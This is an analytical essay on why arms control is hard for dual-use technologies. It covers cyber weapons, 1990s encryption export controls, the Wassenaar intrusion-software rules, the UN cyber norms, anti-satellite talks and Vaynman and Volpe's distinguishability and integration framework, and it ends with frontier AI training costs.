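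Cyber weapons have done most of their damage to businesses. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it wiped computers at companies around the world. A White House assessment put the total cost at about $10 billion. Deaths have been rare and indirect. In 2024 criminals attacked a laboratory supplier to a London hospital trust, and the trust said the following year that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death. On this record, Allen and Chan were right to rate the destructive potential of cyber weapons below that of nuclear ones.

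They rated the complexity of cyber weapons as "varied", and Stuxnet is at the top of the range. Its makers used four zero-days in Windows and knew the plant's equipment in detail. The American Academy reports that Stuxnet's makers first tested it at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. A team writing a program to break centrifuges needs people who understand centrifuges and preferably some centrifuges to test it on, and few organisations have either.

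Phishing is at the cheap end of the range. The attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening an infected attachment or typing a password into a fake page. This takes little skill, and a customer with none can pay someone else to do it. AI systems can now carry out attacks too. Expensive operations also use cheap methods. According to Roguski, phishing helped Stuxnet reach Natanz.

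Theft is the most extreme example of the low cost rating. In June 2013 the US Defense Department acknowledged that intruders had stolen sensitive but unclassified data on the F-35 fighter. The Cato Institute attributes the theft to Chinese espionage. The United States and its partners had spent more than $50 billion developing the aircraft, and the thieves must have spent only a tiny fraction of that. According to the American Academy, the theft significantly reduced the American lead over other countries trying to build similar fighters.

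A country that steals the F-35's designs still has to make the engine and the materials, just as Soviet engineers who had the American bomb design still had to make plutonium. A stolen cyber weapon, by contrast, is ready to use. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. Within a month, hackers whom Washington and London linked to North Korea had used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The makers of NotPetya also used EternalBlue.

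Allen and Chan rated both nuclear and cyber technology high on dual use, but civilian and military uses overlap much more in cyber. Hackers use ordinary computers and programming tools. Even a finished cyber weapon has a peaceful use, because companies hire specialists to attack their own networks and find weak points. Distinguishability is therefore very low, and integration is very high because armed forces, banks and hospitals run much of the same software.

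Monitoring is difficult for outsiders and often for the victims too. Someone who discovers an intruder usually cannot tell whether the purpose is spying or sabotage, since that depends on the payload, which the attacker may install or replace later. Identifying the attacker takes time. The American Academy considers attribution hardest when the weapon is new, the attacker has made no mistakes and the government needs an answer quickly, but it is often much easier when those conditions don't hold.

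### A weapon that loses value when shown

When a nuclear power tests a bomb underground, its rivals' seismographs register the explosion, and its remaining bombs work as well as before. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* explains that nuclear threats are credible partly because governments can clearly communicate their ability and resolve to carry them out.

A government that demonstrates a cyber weapon risks losing it, because the target can repair the flaw the weapon exploits once it knows what that flaw is. The American Academy notes that for this reason attackers can often use a given cyber weapon only once. Libicki (2013), in the RAND Corporation report *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, explains that this makes deterrence difficult, because deterrence works only if rivals have a good idea of what the reprisal would be. According to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking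 for changing could revealing cyber capabilities prevent cyber war* (2013), a demonstration would have to convey that a state has the capability, that it might use it in a particular circumstance, and that the result would really hurt.

One way to make a cyber threat credible is to break into a rival's network and deliberately leave evidence of the intrusion. This proves that the attacker got in, but it is much weaker evidence of how much damage an attack would do. An attacker who can get into an electricity company's network may still be unable to black out a city, and the company will now look for the way in. The more exactly a government describes its threat, the more it helps the target to defend itself.

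War on the Rocks replies that a state with many cyber weapons can spare one, and that its willingness to give one up may itself demonstrate resolve. Healey (2023) disputes the premise that a revealed capability becomes useless, because attackers go on exploiting known vulnerabilities for years. For example, Microsoft released a patch for EternalBlue in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. However, a defence ministry that has just received a threat has more reason than a hospital to install a patch quickly, so a demonstrated weapon is likely to lose its value first against the targets that matter most for deterrence.

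The same weakness affects negotiated limits. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads under a cover without learning their design. No comparable method works for programs, because seeing that a file exists doesn't show what it does, and counting files means little when they are so easy to copy. Roguski argues that an inspector would have to read the code, and that other states could then repair their systems and make the weapon useless. Inspectors would also need access to a government's entire network, because a copy could be anywhere on it, and he thinks no state would accept that. Such access would expose far more than the few extra visits that Khrushchev refused in 1963.

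States could instead give up the vulnerabilities by reporting them to the software makers. Roguski finds that even states with policies of reporting vulnerabilities disclose only about 90% of those they discover, citing testimony by the head of US Cyber Command. They presumably keep the rest for intelligence work and attacks. One White House official called immediate disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

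Negotiators also have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* describes various attempts at one, none of which has won general acceptance. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, who interviewed experts, also list the pace of technical change and the importance of private companies as obstacles to cyber arms control. According to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, Pleil concluded that states should ban certain actions rather than tools, because the experts saw no chance of verification that governments would tolerate. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) are less pessimistic in *Verification in Cyberspace*. They point out that people built cyberspace and can change its technical rules, and they propose things that inspectors might measure. No government has yet tried this approach in a treaty.

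### Encryption as a munition

Governments have more experience controlling the sale of software than limiting its military use. Their longest attempt to control sales involved encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

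During the Cold War most users of strong encryption were soldiers, spies and diplomats. The United States put it on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. This was workable while encryption came in specialised machines, but by the early 1990s it was part of office software. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market programs for export, but generally only if their encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

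Some companies therefore made two versions of a product. Netscape, which sold the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a message encrypted with the export version. The search took about eight days on some 120 workstations, a number many universities could have spared.

Foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted about 800 encryption products from 35 other countries. A committee of the US National Research Council estimated in 1996 that the export controls were costing American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales.

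The government also had trouble stopping exports of text. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and other people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could take abroad and scan. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A federal judge and then an appeals panel agreed that source code was protected speech, but the appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case.

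The US government loosened its export controls on encryption in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. It allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a means for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began allowing exports of retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

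The policy probably helped the NSA by keeping strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the 1990s. It gave way because civilian use of encryption had outgrown military use. People had begun sending credit card numbers over the internet, and American companies wanted to protect foreign customers with the same software they sold at home. The weakened versions outlasted the rule. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short "export" keys, and that an attacker could trick some up-to-date browsers into using them.

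### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

In 2013 governments tried again with a narrower target. European companies had been selling governments software for breaking into phones and computers, and researchers had found it on dissidents' devices. That December the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, added items connected with "intrusion software" to its control list. Each member applies the list through its own laws.

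Under the definition Roguski quotes, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract data or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because somebody carrying an infected laptop across a border might then have needed a licence.

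Security researchers objected mainly to the control on knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and sends it to the manufacturer, perhaps in another country. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015, researchers feared they would need a licence to send such a program, or even to explain the flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office. Criminals could use the flaw while the researcher waited for a licence. The draft also covered tools that companies use to test their own defences. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about the controls.

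The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and abandoned the draft. The United States then asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software control to tools that command and control intrusion software. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and also exempted much routine security work.

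The amended control can affect companies that sell spyware, because they have offices, customers and invoices. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of one such company, Hacking Team. The control does not restrict a government's own hackers. Roguski doubts that states would accept limits on their own cyber weapons based on the same definition, since their police and intelligence services also rely on breaking into computers.

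### What states agreed instead

In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for how states should use information and communications technology. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. The norms are voluntary, and because they cover conduct, they don't need to define a weapon.

Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its electricity supply, or attack the teams that respond to its computer emergencies. They should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack if it asks, cooperate against criminals and terrorists, protect their own infrastructure and the supply chain, and encourage people to report vulnerabilities.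 They should also respect human rights online and consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident.

No inspectors check whether states follow these norms. A government that believes another has broken one can accuse it publicly and impose sanctions, but Roguski finds that this has had only limited influence. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which blamed Russia. The infrastructure norm's wording also leaves a gap, because hackers who break into a power company but damage nothing have arguably not violated it, although the victim has good reason to fear them. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had got into US infrastructure networks to prepare for a future conflict, which China denied.

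A promise between the United States and China had similar problems. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, though the decline had started before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement also did not clearly cover spying on military projects such as the F-35.

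The UN talks have become permanent. A working group open to all members adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, held an organisational session in March 2026 and is to hold a plenary every year, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states with less expertise.

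NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again called for legally binding agreements at the first substantive session, in July 2026. The final day's transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), records Russia complaining of "politicized" discussion after Italy raised attacks on Ukraine. Ukraine defended public accusations and sanctions as a joint protest against malicious behaviour. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, promised to keep making decisions by consensus, which gives each of these governments a veto. Two groups, one on specific security problems and one on building expertise, are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, but neither has a mandate to negotiate limits on weapons. The 2027 plenary will consider their results.

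### The American Academy's comparison

The American Academy published its study in 2016, a year before the Belfer report. The Academy study's last chapter, Harris's *Concluding Observations*, ranks three technologies by how well governments can control them, from nuclear technology, the easiest, through biotechnology to information technology, the hardest. Harris follows a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which ranked the corresponding weapons in the same order.

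| Feature | Belfer rating for cyber | Harris on information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | Below nuclear weapons | Nuisance to large-scale economic damage; loss of life only indirectly |
| Cost | Low | Many weapons very cheap |
| Complexity | Varied | Many weapons very easy to produce; advanced ones challenging |
| Dual use | High | Unlimited legitimate applications |
| Difficulty of monitoring | High | No special materials or facilities |

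The two studies agree closely on cyber weapons. They differ on the dual use of nuclear technology, which Allen and Chan also rate high. Harris counts only a few civilian applications, chiefly energy and research, and thinks this made nuclear technology easier to govern. Her version is more useful for explaining arms control because it distinguishes a technology with a few civilian plants from one with billions of civilian devices.

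Harris also lists 27 kinds of international and national measures and records which technologies have them. Biotechnology has 25, nuclear technology has 22 (one of them only partial), and information technology has 5. The five are the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, its members' own export controls, national laws against hacking and a professional code of ethics. Although biotechnology has the most measures, only nuclear technology has international inspection of civilian activities, which probably matters more than several codes and guidelines.

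Harris attributes the lack of cyber limits partly to the absence of "choke points" where governments could apply controls, as they can with the production of fissile material. She gives at least as much weight to the stakes, arguing that governments have accepted restrictions on their own conduct mainly when they feared great loss of life. Her cases can't show how much each explanation matters, since cyber weapons have no choke points and haven't caused mass deaths. She adds that governments want something in return for accepting limits. The NPT offered them civilian nuclear technology, but nobody could make a similar offer of computing because they already have computers.

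## Anti-satellite weapons and the record of other arms

By the late 1970s only the United States and the Soviet Union had built weapons that could attack a satellite in orbit. The weapons were expensive and required great engineering skill to build, so on two of the Belfer report's five features they were much more like nuclear weapons than cyber weapons. Both governments also saw that an arms race in space could make war more likely. They tried to negotiate limits in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time.

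In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace these failures through declassified American documents. The Carter administration wanted a ban it could verify, but senior officials were already warning in 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult because so many spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons. For example, a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

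Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, the reusable American spacecraft that first flew in 1981. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian and refused. They insisted that it would not be used against satellites "in any respect", but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. The Soviet worry had some basis, since in 1984 a Shuttle crew collected two stranded communications satellites and brought them back to Earth. The Americans had similar suspicions. In 1982 the CIA expected a planned Soviet space station to give the Soviet military cover for anti-satellite research.

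Some scholars blame the failure on the collapse of relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had already stalled by then, and that the same two governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles in June 1979.

In March 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it was "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems developed for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspecting spacecraft might have helped, but the administration thought the information inspectors gained could "create an unacceptable risk" to American military and civilian activities in space. In the last round of talks American officials still stressed the need for inspections but would not accept them on their own spacecraft. Yet in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed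 to intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

The 1984 report came from an administration that was developing its own anti-satellite missile, which it tested against a satellite in 1985. A government that wants to keep a weapon has good reason to emphasise how hard a ban would be to verify, so the report is not neutral evidence. Opponents of the nuclear test ban had also emphasised verification problems twenty years earlier. But the Carter administration wanted an anti-satellite ban, and its officials described the same difficulty.

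### Detecting cheating and disclosing secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman had already offered a general theory of this difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals who spend heavily on weapons could in principle negotiate the same outcome and save the money, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Too little information would let a state cheat without being caught, while too much could show its rival where and how to attack. For some weapons, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

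Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off worse. Nearly all military technology is dual-use, so they replace that label with distinguishability and integration. They judge distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a microbe grown for a vaccine may look just like one grown for a weapon.
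- **Development pathways.** Civilian and military versions may come from the same equipment and manufacturing methods, or from different ones.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s long-range missiles stood in underground silos at isolated sites, while rockets for space missions stood on open launch pads.
- **Conversion speed.** If a state needs a long time to turn the civilian version into a weapon, others have longer to notice.

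Vaynman and Volpe use "integration" to mean how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. They judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads more easily. They score military and civilian integration separately. Artillery, for example, is common in armies, but its main civilian use is triggering controlled avalanches.

Integration matters because inspectors see more than they came to check. If two countries agreed to ban armed drones, an inspector in a civilian drone factory might learn how the company makes its power systems, which a foreign competitor could copy, and how many military drones the country could build in wartime. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learns a lot about that country's nuclear industry but little about its tanks or aircraft.

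An agreement therefore needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and monitoring can do more harm when integration is high. Combining the two variables gives four sets of expectations.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Niche (low integration)** | "Permissive zone": best prospects, with few problems of either kind | "Detection constraint": modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities |
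| **Widespread (high integration)** | "Disclosure constraint": modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections | "Dead zone": worst prospects, because an agreement needs inspections that states will not accept |

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, satellites moved from the best cell for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies could usually tell what each Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspecting satellites. By the 1980s satellites had become more versatile, armies depended on them for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors bought satellite services.

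Long-range rockets became easier to limit. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

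These two histories are better evidence than a comparison of nuclear and cyber weapons, because the same two rivals were dealing with the same technology before and after it changed. But spy satellites also improved, and the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles. On spy satellites, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets and their launch sites. That doesn't rule out parity as a cause, since Moscow may have become more willing to accept a freeze once it was no longer behind.

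### The test on 24 technologies

For a broader test, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used in the modern era as a distinct weapon or a vehicle for carrying weapons. They drew candidates from earlier studies, the texts of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, and histories of failed negotiations. They ended up with 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 episodes.

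They scored each episode high or low on both properties, using a published codebook. They then looked at whether states had reached or considered an agreement, how the parties monitored it, and whether the records showed negotiators worrying about detection or disclosure.

| Cell | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Vaynman and Volpe's verdict on their theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | 2 | Strong support in both |
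| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated powers | Strong in 13, neutral in 3 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 3 | Strong in 4, neutral in 2 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 1 | Strong in 4, moderate in 1 |

The largest group consists mostly of conventional arms such as aircraft, artillery and warships. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the great powers' fleets without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Later treaties that allowed inspections often restricted where inspectors could look or for how long.

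Nuclear technology is in the "detection constraint" cell, even though the Belfer report rates it as relatively easy to monitor, because a plant can be easy to find but hard to interpret. An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". States accepted IAEA inspections, on this account, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals few other secrets. West German officials did worry in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack West Germany by showing that it was not building a bomb.

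The "dead zone" contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles, and biological weapons since 1953. States considered limits on the first three but agreed to none. The only agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that this exception fits their theory, because states could agree on the ban only by leaving out verification. Vaccine and weapons factories can use the same equipment, and biotechnology companies have valuable secrets. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk, which is the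 trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Still, most countries appear to keep to the convention, so the "dead zone" may prevent only verified agreements.

### How much the test proves

Distinguishability predicts agreements very well in this data set. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. There is much less evidence that integration matters. Among the technologies that were hard to distinguish, states reached agreements in 3 of the 6 niche episodes and 1 of the 5 widespread ones. With so few cases, reclassifying a single weapon could remove most of that difference.

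Vaynman and Volpe score chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identically, as hard to distinguish, with low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put chemical weapons in the "detection constraint" cell, because few military units used them, and biological weapons in the "dead zone". One of the two is a good candidate for reclassification. Moving chemical weapons to the "dead zone" would place the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 there, and its intrusive inspection system makes it the kind of agreement that should fail according to the theory. Moving biological weapons to the "detection constraint" cell would leave the "dead zone" without exceptions, but their convention has no inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements in that cell to have intrusive ones.

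Other decisions also favour the theory. Motor vehicles count as strong support, although the data set records no attempt to limit them. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which also have no agreements, count as neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits. The cyber entry is debatable too, because Vaynman and Volpe count multilateral export controls as agreements but record none on cyber weapons, despite the Wassenaar control on intrusion software.

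Support is also easy to find in the middle cells, where the theory predicts difficulties rather than success or failure. The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear safeguards both count as strong support for the same hypothesis. Vaynman and Volpe find no episode that contradicts their theory, but this is less impressive because they scored the cases themselves and knew how each negotiation had ended. Their codebook does let other researchers repeat the scoring.

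### What happened after states agreed

Scharre and Lamberth judge success by restraint in practice, with or without a treaty. Both superpowers demonstrated anti-satellite weapons and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth count this tacit restraint as a success, while Vaynman and Volpe record failed talks. Vaynman and Volpe also count agreements limiting submarines as support for their theory, whereas Scharre and Lamberth list the rules on using submarines in war as a failure.

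The rules for submarine warfare required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. To do so, the submarine had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could shoot at it or ram it. Germany tried to follow the rules early in both world wars and gave up both times. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The rules failed because commanders couldn't obey them without losing the submarine's main advantage, not because submarines were hard to tell from cargo ships.

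Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They attribute each result to how desirable and feasible the limit was. They rate well over half the attempts as successful, at least for a time, and only six as outright failures. One failure was the medieval popes' ban on using crossbows against Christians, which rulers ignored because crossbows worked so well.

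Landmines are a useful case because the rule changed while the weapon stayed much the same. A 1980 protocol allowed armies to lay mines but regulated where and how. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned antipersonnel mines completely, and states have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million of them, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth conclude more generally that complete bans hold better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The distinguishability and integration of mines therefore cannot explain why the two agreements had different results.

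Fear of retaliation also matters. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against an enemy that could reply in kind. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

This historical review has weaknesses. Scharre and Lamberth derived their criteria from the same cases that the criteria are meant to explain. They also have no fixed scale for military value or horribleness, which makes it easy to decide that a weapon had little value after learning that states gave it up. Their list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, which makes arms control look more successful than it has been. Some of the successes may also have required little restraint. For example, no country has put nuclear weapons on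 the seabed, but it is unclear whether any badly wanted to.

### Politics

Vaynman and Volpe hold political causes constant to isolate the effect of technology, and they don't claim that technology decides the outcome. In actual negotiations, political causes can't be held constant. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were no harder to recognise in 2019 than in 1987, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations and growing concern in the United States and Russia about China's missiles, which it did not cover. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the Ottawa Treaty because they fear a Russian invasion, although landmines themselves had hardly changed.

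Governments also negotiate for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A government seeking advantage might reject a ban it could easily verify, because it expects to win the race. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, both sides have to be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

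Technology therefore explains what kind of agreement states can reach better than it explains whether they will reach one. If both sides want a limit, the four cells suggest whether states can monitor it with satellites alone or will need inspectors, and how much those inspectors might reveal. Even a weapon in the "permissive zone" will stay unrestricted if one side doesn't want a limit.

### What the two studies imply for AI

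Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any evidence of its purpose found only in its code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because they would be using similar systems throughout their armed forces and economies.

But AI is not one of the 24 technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe's own rule would exclude it. The rule leaves out anything that cannot be a weapon or weapon platform by itself, such as microprocessors, electricity, stealth, communications and manufacturing methods. They describe AI as an enabling technology, which puts it in the same class as electricity. They say including this class would have strengthened their results, because most of these technologies are widespread, hard to distinguish and free of international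 limits. They left the class out because, in their view, states would gain little from limiting it. If that is right, the lack of a treaty on electricity is poor evidence about AI, which governments may come to fear enough to want limits. The prediction also concerns only software, while the chips and data centres used to train models might score differently.

Scharre and Lamberth are more hopeful about limits on particular military uses of AI. They concede that a general rule of "no AI" would be about as unclear as a rule of "no industrialisation" would have been in the nineteenth century, but point out that states regulated particular products of industry, including poison gas and exploding bullets, without restricting chemistry or engines. This shows only that the breadth of a technology doesn't rule out narrow limits. Scharre and Lamberth also accept that outsiders may be unable to see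 what software a weapon runs, and that its owner could change the software after inspectors leave.

States can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting something else. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including those with conventional warheads, because inspectors could check a missile's type more easily than what it carried. As a result, the United States and the Soviet Union also gave up conventional missiles they might have wanted.

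For technologies in the "dead zone", Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, even though states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. The history of submarines and bombing suggests that such rules often fail in war. They may do better in peacetime, when states give up less by following them. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such a test can scatter thousands of pieces of debris, so other countries could detect a violation by tracking the debris, without inspecting American satellites.

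## Building a frontier model and copying one: cost and complexity

Allen and Chan rated AI's cost and complexity as both "potentially low", based mostly on examples of people using AI. In late 2026 a capable model can cost nothing or several hundred million dollars, depending on how someone gets it. A developer can train a model better than any that exists, or train one as good a few years later. Others can download an open-weight model, whose owner has published its weights, or steal or imitate a model the owner keeps private.

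### Training a model before anyone else

Most of the money for a new frontier model goes on chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculated the cost of each model's final training run by adding the run's share of the equipment price to the cost of electricity. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

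The record training cost has since risen about tenfold. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The run took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million hours of computing time on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. With 100,000 H100s running day and night, that would take more than three months. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, also finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, but he uses Epoch AI's database, so this is not independent confirmation. Developers seldom publish such figures, so Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimates on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. In an earlier study, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

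For a developer trying to be first, cost and complexity are both high, and the final training run is only part of the expense. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. In an earlier Epoch AI study, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year.

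The number of such developers depends on the cutoff. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In the figures Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models above 155. xAI, which has paid for a very large training run, brings the number of American companies to five. In China, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had models at about 150 to 152, and DeepSeek was a little behind them. In total, about nine developers are at or near the frontier, all based in the United States or China.

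The Manhattan Project cost nearly 1% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $300 billion, roughly 600 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4 and 60 times what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A rich country could therefore afford a frontier model much more easily than the United States could afford the first bomb, if it could get the chips and staff.

Spending on data centres is far larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the American building programme as bigger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme at their peaks. But the Manhattan Project's plants made one product for one customer, and the government would have recovered very little if the bomb had failed. Technology companies, by contrast, expect customers to pay for their data centres, which run chatbots, online advertising and other firms' software as well as training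 new models. If a model disappoints, its developer can use the chips for something else or rent them out. The American total also covers several rival companies, and most of it would not count towards the cost of any one model.

### Training an equally good model later

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute with a simple equation:

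C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since the models in a generation share a training method. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to a rise in b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

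This figure is very uncertain. The central estimates from the three LLaMA generations were factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the highest estimates, which come from LLaMA 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude them. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

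If a developer spends $500 million on a training run and the price of computing then stays the same, the cost of matching that model three years later depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| None | $500 million |
| 3-fold | $18.5 million |
| 6-fold | $2.3 million |
| 50-fold | $4,000 |

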